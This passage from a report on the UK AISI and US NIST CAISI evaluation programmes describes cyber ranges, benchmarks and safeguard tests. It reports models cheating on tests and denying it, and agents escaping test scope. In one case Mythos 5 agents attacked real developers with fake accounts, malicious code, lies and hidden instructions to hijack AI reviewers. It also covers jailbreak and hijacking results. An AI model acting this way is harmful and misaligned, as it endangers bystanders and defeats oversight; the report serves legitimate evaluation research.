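The centre would also need to verify Scale's results itself before relying on them. Scale builds testing systems for private customers as well as governments, and in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company. There is no sign that Scale favoured anyone's model on DualChem, but a government that wants independent evidence about Meta's models shouldn't have to get it from a company that Meta partly owns.

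### Privacy, procurement and agents

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Confidentiality is a common problem in frontier testing because developers don't want to hand over their models and governments don't want to show developers their secret questions. If OpenMined's methods let each side protect its material, the centre could run more sensitive tests without first winning the developer's full trust.

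The centre also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try different models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the centre is to help GSA select and interpret benchmarks and test models in real government work. The two agencies also plan guidelines and checklists that others can adopt. GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about its criteria or about whether it would publish the assessments.

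Procurement could give the government leverage that the centre lacks. In a separate draft contract clause, GSA proposed giving the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys, including for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". A company that wanted the contract would have to accept the tests. The clause would help with models already on sale to agencies but not necessarily with unreleased ones, and testing for "unsolicited ideological content" could mix political judgements with technical ones.

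The centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to make agents secure and interoperable, meaning that they can work with tools and other agents from different companies. If an agent books a hotel for its user, for example, the hotel's system has to verify whom the agent represents and what it has permission to buy, and it can't easily support a different method for every AI company. Common standards suit this problem well, but they only work if many companies adopt them. They would also make agents easier to test, although the testing itself would still have to be done separately.

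### The TRAINS Taskforce

The centre also convenes people within the government. In November 2024, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes the taskforce's role. The centre arranges access to models through its agreements with developers, which also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can join the tests and give regular feedback through the taskforce. A weapons specialist at a national laboratory can therefore help judge a model's answer without leaving her job or telling the company what she knows.

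This is probably the most useful form of convening for dangerous capabilities. Few nuclear or biological weapons specialists would move to a small centre at NIST, and a centre that hired them would have too little work for most of them between tests. The members also don't work for the companies whose models they test. However, the centre has no power to assign these experts, so it may have to do without them if their own agencies need them in the week before a model's release.

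### NIST's own examinations

NIST sometimes does the testing itself, as in the face recognition tests it has run in various forms since 2000. Developers submit software that follows a common format, and NIST staff run it on the agency's own computers against images the developers haven't seen. NIST then publishes the results, which identify the developers by name.

These tests have produced unwelcome findings. In 2019, NIST published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The developers had volunteered for the tests, but they couldn't choose the images or change the scores. Buyers could also see that some algorithms did much better than others, so developers with good algorithms had a reason to take part.

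NIST is now applying this approach to newer AI. On 27 July 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on "blind" datasets that developers can't use for training. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes two ways to take part. People with an original dataset can submit it with a task to see how leading models perform. Developers can submit a model to see how it compares with others on the growing collection of tasks.

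The programme starts with models that process both images and text, and its first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Its organisers work in NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, outside the centre. The programme gives NIST more evaluation capacity, since the agency holds the questions and does the scoring. But it measures general performance in these fields, and a good score on a genomics task is weak evidence of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

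Frontier models are also harder to test than face recognition software. A face recognition company can send NIST a finished program, but to test a closed model, the examiner normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer may see them.

### The case for convening

No government laboratory can test every AI system in every setting where people use it. A hospital and a bank may use the same model in different ways, and each knows its own work better than a central tester would. If NIST writes a good method, thousands of organisations can apply it. NIST can also draw on far more expertise than it could afford to employ. If each of the consortium's 280 members lent one expert for one day a week, NIST would have the equivalent of 56 full-time specialists, more than half of AISI's technical staff of about 100.

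Agreement on methods makes results from different laboratories comparable. If one laboratory reports that a model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 40%, the difference might come from the model, or the first laboratory may have allowed ten attempts at each task and the second only one. Companies are also more likely to follow a voluntary standard if their own engineers helped write it and found it workable.

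A single public tester can make mistakes, lose its budget or come under political pressure. If the methods are public and many organisations know how to use them, others can check its results or continue its work. This is a serious argument in a country whose government has changed its testing centre's name and priorities within three years.

When NIST called for members in November 2023, it also argued that the institute should be "highly interactive" because the technology was emerging so quickly. It hoped the consortium would help the community's approach to safety keep up. Engineers do often hear about a new problem before officials do, but in practice this is the weakest part of NIST's case for the consortium, because the consortium went through a long quiet period.

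The main objection is that companies help write the methods used to judge them, and can shape those methods to their advantage. Suppose a draft tells evaluators to test every model with its safeguards removed, to see its full capabilities. Developers might argue that this is costly and risky, and get "where feasible" added. The public would then learn less, even if every later test were honest. Companies may also want their own products to become the standard. The chipmaker Nvidia planned to bring its open-source safety and red-teaming tools to the consortium, according to The Fast Mode. Free tools are helpful, but the company that makes them also benefits when others build on them.

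Supporters of convening can reply that officials who shut developers out would know less about how models work and would write tests that are easier to fool. The membership includes universities and civil society groups as well as companies, anyone can comment on the public drafts, and NIST's staff decide what goes into the final text. Most importantly, developers can help write a test method without seeing the test itself. Face recognition developers, for example, know what NIST measures and how it scores them, but they never see the test images.

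This reply is convincing for tests with secret questions and an examiner who has no stake in the result, but less so for the consortium. The founding notice promised "open and transparent" work, but the 2026 agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a short fixed text. Members must send NIST a draft of any opinion article about the consortium for clearance. If a developer persuaded a task group to weaken a method, a member who disagreed would have trouble saying so publicly.

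NIST could fix much of this with little effort by publishing each task group's membership and minutes, and by letting members record their dissent. It already invites public comments on its draft guidance, so it would only have to open up the earlier stage, when members decide what the draft should contain.

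## What has the UK institute tested itself, and how?

AISI's researchers write most of their tests, run them on the institute's own systems and interpret the results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of this work and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The tests range from chemistry and biology to AI's influence on people, but AISI has published the most detail about hacking.

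### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives enough detail to follow most of the process.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first has to choose which models to test. It says that in its first year it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. Developers can also withhold closed models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies would keep some new models from AISI that September.

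Developers usually add filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests to a model. AISI can switch these off for its tests, because a model that refuses to hack gets the same score as one that can't. The results then show what someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could do.

Most of AISI's shorter hacking tasks are "capture-the-flag" challenges, a format from human security competitions. The model has to break into a system or take apart a program to find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. AISI grades each challenge by the skill a human would need to solve it: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert.

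A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a computer through a scaffold, software that carries out the model's commands and sends back the output. In its early tests, AISI (2024) gave models a command line, a Python interpreter and the ability to edit files. For harder challenges, it added the specialist software that human competitors use.

AISI also has to decide how long a model may keep trying, which it measures in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview had about five attempts at each challenge, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. A low limit can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models succeeded more often when they could use more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could also pay for.

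Scoring is easy because a computer can check whether the model found the right flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The most capable models in AISI's May 2024 tests solved a little more than half of a set of challenges meant for high school students.

A correct flag doesn't prove that the model solved the challenge, because it may have found the answer online or in the testing software. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

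AISI also works with developers on what it finds, which is most useful for safeguards because a company can fix a weakness before criminals discover it. AISI's red team has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards under voluntary arrangements, and by July 2026 it was also testing the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models internally.

### Inspect

AISI runs its evaluations with Inspect, a software framework it wrote and released for free in spring 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" and a "scorer". The solver defines how the model works on each task, including its instructions, its tools and how many turns it gets. The scorer determines whether the model succeeded, either by checking for an exact answer, such as a flag, or by having another model grade a longer response.

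Because the parts are separate, a tester can run an old test on a new model by changing little more than the model's name. She can also give the same model better tools and see how much its score improves. Inspect records each run, so colleagues can read what the model did.

AISI has continued to add to the framework. In November 2024 it released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. In August 2025 it released a toolkit for running agents inside sandboxes, which are environments sealed off from other systems. In 2026 it released tools for reading long transcripts and for deciding when further runs of a test would add too little to be worth the money.

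Other evaluators use Inspect too. METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, switched to it from its own software. Shared software makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test if both have the same tasks, but AISI keeps some of its tasks secret.

### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many skills. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

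Counting steps lets AISI compare models that never finish. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts without finishing. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. AISI then tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, where the earlier version had got stuck in the office network.

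The model completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that it is capable of it. Even one genuine completion would have shown this, because guessing would not get a model through all 32 steps.

They are much less informative about how often the model would succeed. If we treat the attempts as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from 3 to 6 completions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing the range on any attempt, their totals over ten attempts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

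The uncertainty matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At a 30% success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. At 7%, the chance is still about 30%. But this assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas defenders on a real network might detect the first clumsy attempt and block any more.

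The model also started with access to the network, so the range didn't test whether it could break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How often models cheat

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models try to cheat on its hacking tests. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope. The tests require models to hack, but only certain targets. AISI didn't prompt any models to cheat.

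AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. A separate language model then examined every run, including the tested model's written reasoning and actions. AISI refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and most of the counts are calculated from the percentages.

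| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 37 | 7.8% |

The gap in cheating rates between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be chance, while the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be noise. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI suspects that how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats these rates as minimums.

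Some models looked up solutions online, while others probed the testing software for answers or attacked computers that weren't part of the task. Asking them about it afterwards didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

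AISI says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It can't be sure, because cheating that fooled both the monitor and the human readers would leave no sign in the score. Checking for cheating also takes time, which is a problem for an evaluator who has to report before a model's release.

One case in the study should have worried AISI more than it did. Its staff had mistakenly set the model a challenge that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. A security alert went off, and no damage followed. AISI published this account on 21 July.

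### The July 2026 incident

A week later, AISI discovered that agents in another of its tests had been targeting real people. From 25 to 28 July its staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

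AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

The most serious episode began when a Mythos 5 agent, looking for a way into the simulated network, came across two real software developers. It treated them as part of the exercise because keywords and internet addresses happened to match, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix to a public project, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who approved of it.

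Another GitHub user noticed that the code was malicious. The agent denied wrongdoing, submitted a new version of the harmful code and claimed to have fixed an accident. It also sent the developers deceptive messages and hid instructions meant to hijack any AI coding assistant that reviewed its work. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published its account details for other agents working on the same challenge to use, and some later agents did. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with several internet services and used them to set up attack infrastructure outside the range. The attack failed for a technical reason.

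AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI found no lasting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases the attack had failed only because someone was paying attention. It made the incident public on 4 August, the same day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

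Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, as OpenAI noted in its account, but it didn't specify what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour. The configuration error doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

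The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI says that evaluators commonly used this set-up and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models, but admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Willison's argument is stronger, because AISI had just published a case of a model using the open internet to attack its systems. He slightly overstates the problem when he says there was no network sandboxing "at all", since the agents ran in virtual machines that kept them away from AISI's other systems, and none of them broke out.

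AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and they control more precisely what the agents can reach. New monitoring is meant to flag or block forbidden actions during a run. AISI also redesigned its evaluations assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and added checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

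AISI planned an outside review by METR and scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of the work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most testing.

When AISI tests a dangerous model, a mistake can hurt strangers, embarrass the government and halt the most important tests for about two months. A body that only writes guidance doesn't run this risk. Hiring a contractor wouldn't remove it. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during its own evaluations, after someone left a third party's testing environment connected to the internet. But because AISI ran its July tests itself, its staff could stop every run within an hour, read all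 the transcripts and publish what went wrong.

### Repeating the behaviour in a simulation

AISI based a new kind of test on the incident. Before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, its researchers put OpenAI's model into a sandbox that simulated the internet, including software projects and their maintainers. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, they first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task to see whether it would continue with an attack outside the permitted scope.

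GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that the target uses) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Like Mythos 5 in July, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers. It also used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

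AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. The attacks continued, but only occasionally. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

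AISI got the 29.2% figure after switching off the classifiers that should block such attacks and starting the model from a point where honest methods had already failed. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone in normal use. The model may also have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result, which AISI considers the main limitation.

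The same model looked better in another simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra drew 34 serious warnings across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better on most work and worse in the situation that AISI built. Testers who hadn't seen the July incident might not have thought to build that situation.

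In October, AISI returned to Mythos 5 to test whether it had attacked real people because it thought they were simulated. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions up to a certain point, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked, or reasoned that the target must be simulated after all.

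Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so between 0 and 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This suggests that the model itself was a large part of the problem, along with AISI's set-up. However, replays from a single point are weak evidence of how often a model would reach that point on its own.

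### A harder range

AISI's most ambitious range, "Zero Energy", imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for offices, system administrators and researchers. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker, and AISI ran it with the internet switched off. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

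On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had succeeded on its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are stronger evidence about reliability than the earlier 3 out of 10, because a model that succeeded only three times in four would manage 12 in a row about 3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Running the test therefore costs much less than the five months of staff work needed to build it.

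The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they didn't work well inside the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but not whether they could have got in.

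This was at least the third set-up error in AISI's published cyber tests of 2026, after the impossible challenge in the cheating study and the faulty prompts in July. To its credit, AISI disclosed all three itself. But the errors suggest that its staff are building complicated tests faster than they can check them, perhaps because models keep solving the old ones.

### Safeguard tests and outside help

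AISI's red team has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the safeguards are improving. The team looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. The time it needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of the Trends Report. Protection still varied between companies.

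The largest testing figures attributed to AISI appear to come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025 with AISI as a partner. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* credits AISI with evaluating 22 anonymised models through 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4%. The totals match those of the competition, where members of the public made the attempts. A competition is a good way to get far more attacks than a red team could write, although the sponsor has less control over what people try.

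AISI has used outsiders since the beginning. In early 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. In November 2024 it offered bounties for new tests and scaffolds. It also funded interviews by the research group Epoch AI, and in April 2025 it announced 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI.

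Most of this work contributes to AISI's testing but doesn't replace it. For example, SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, but AISI ran the models and wrote up the results. AISI says its own staff spent thousands of hours on its evaluation suites in its first year.

### Few reports on single models

For its first two years, AISI published much less about individual models than its testing would have allowed. It published full reports with the NIST centre on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December. Its next full report on a single model, the Mythos Preview evaluation, came almost 16 months later.

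In the meantime, AISI published methods, software and research on subjects such as political persuasion, and in November 2025 it described alignment tests of three Claude models. The Trends Report, published a month later, pooled results from many models. Pooling is a good way to show how quickly abilities are growing, but a hospital or bank can't use the pooled results to find out whether the model it wants to buy is safe.

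From April 2026, AISI reported much more often on named models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and the two Astra models. Those reports covered hacking or unsanctioned attacks, so the public still knew far less about how the same models performed on AISI's chemical and biological tests.

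## What has the NIST centre tested itself, and with what resources?

The NIST centre runs its own tests as well as convening other people. In May 2026 NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Some tests may have been classified, since the centre's agreements allow this.

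### What is public about the 40 evaluations

NIST gave a total of 40 evaluations but didn't list the models, dates or results. It also didn't say what counts as an evaluation, so the 40 could range from a rerun of an old benchmark on an updated model to weeks of attacks on a new one. Over the 30 months since the centre's creation, 40 evaluations would average about four every three months.

By then the centre had published about five reports on named models. Two, written with AISI, covered the American models o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The others covered Chinese open-weight models. NIST's wording suggests that all 40 tests were done under agreements with developers. If so, the 40 exclude the tests of Chinese models, which the centre could download without an agreement, and the public has full reports on only about two of the 40.

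A few details of the unpublished work have become public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration's export controls took the model offline, although the results apparently had little influence on that decision. It also reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from the NIST centre.

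That is a poor record, but it doesn't prove that the centre found nothing. Its agreements provide for private feedback that leads to "voluntary product improvements", and a developer can fix a fault without saying who reported it. The centre's most valuable result might also be a classified finding about weapons that never appears in public. The total of 40 is good evidence that the centre tests models regularly, but we can infer little from it about the quality of those tests.

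### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The centre's work on Chinese models is much easier to examine. President Trump's AI Action Plan required the centre to study them, and on 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The centre compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies.

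The table below compares DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, with three of the American ones. The scores are percentages of tasks solved and come from the follow-up report CAISI published that December on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
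| Cybench | Capture-the-flag hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
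| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight. The gap was under one point on general knowledge and more than 33 points on Cybench. NIST said that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and hacking.

The hacking scores are less precise than their decimal places imply, because the centre's version of CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks. If we treat these as a random sample of such tasks, Opus 4's 30-point lead over V3.1 has a margin of error of about 34 points. The real margin of error is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks, but another set of 15 could have given a noticeably different gap.

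The centre also tested two kinds of security. The first was resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent abandons its user's task and works for the attacker. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio doesn't give the underlying rates, which a company choosing a model would want to know. It could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%.

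The second kind was resistance to jailbreaks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

NIST also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

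### Were the comparisons fair?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made it "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results don't support that broad a conclusion, partly because the comparison depends on which American model is chosen.

A company that wants to run a model on its own machines can't choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their developers don't publish the parameters. Of the American models in the table, it could run only gpt-oss, which DeepSeek V3.1 beat on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on hacking. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on three. The claim that DeepSeek trailed the best American model is correct, but many buyers of open-weight models would have found DeepSeek the more capable option.

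The cost finding has a similar problem. NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable" American models, but the figure came from a comparison with one small, cheap model. That comparison is a reasonable way to find out whether a buyer could get the same performance for less, but it isn't evidence that American models are generally cheaper.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who builds AI models himself, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He points out that NIST's report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek's models. A model that outsiders can easily trick is importantly different from one designed to work against its users. But the hijacking results are no less worrying for a customer, because a company whose agent hands over its passwords has lost them whether or not DeepSeek intended it.

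CAISI handled cost better in its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. Its staff explained how they chose the American reference model. They ruled out models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks they compared, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result under the same Commerce Secretary, which is some evidence that its staff weren't simply looking for numbers that suited him.

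### Private tests and a common scale

The V4 evaluation also shows why a government might want its own benchmarks. DeepSeek's published scores put V4 about level with two-month-old American models. The centre put it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

One of the tests was PortBench, which is private and has a model rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, where V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%.

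GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell from 73% to 41%, almost the same drop as DeepSeek's model, so the drop does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on the public test. PortBench may be harder, and so better at separating the strongest models from the rest. Either way, the centre found a drop that the developer's own figures did not show.

The centre combines results from different tests into one score, using a statistical model of the kind NIST describes in AI 800-3. By May 2026 the scores drew on results from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models. Each additional 400 points multiplies an AI model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

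This scale is useful for comparing many models over a long period, but less useful for judging a particular danger, because a single score can obscure exceptional hacking ability in a model that is average at mathematics. The centre's next report addressed this by scoring hacking on a separate scale.

### Inside a later test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the centre works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and the centre's report is dated 8 July. CAISI staff downloaded the parameters and ran the model on cloud servers they controlled. They then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly.

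The centre used Inspect, AISI's free software, to run the tests that use agents, and rebuilt ExploitBench to work with it. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards points according to how powerful an attack the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, Opus 4.8 earned 38%, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Mythos Preview earned 57%.

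For these capability tests, the centre used non-public versions of the three American models without their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers. It therefore had deeper access to leading closed models in mid-2026 than an ordinary customer. The models still had the refusals their developers had trained into them, so the scores may understate what they could do.

In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no harmful purpose. A criminal could therefore get much of the same help by leaving out the reason for asking.

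The centre found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would therefore count against the model, even though it might not help anyone.

When it compared safeguards, the centre tested the American models with all their public protections, including classifiers, but the Chinese ones without any added protection. Its reason is that users would get the models in this form if the Chinese ones ran on a customer's own servers. The comparison is fair for those customers, but someone using Z.ai's online service might get different results. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also remove its refusals altogether, so these tests measure only the easiest route to misuse.

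The centre tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This method follows a lesson from the centre's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that a model may resist every known attack and still have weaknesses of its own. NIST explained this when the centre released its improvements to AgentDojo, a free framework for testing hijacking.

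### Agents that cheat

The centre published a study of cheating in December 2025, seven months before AISI's. Two of its staff, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, described building an AI tool to search old test transcripts. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

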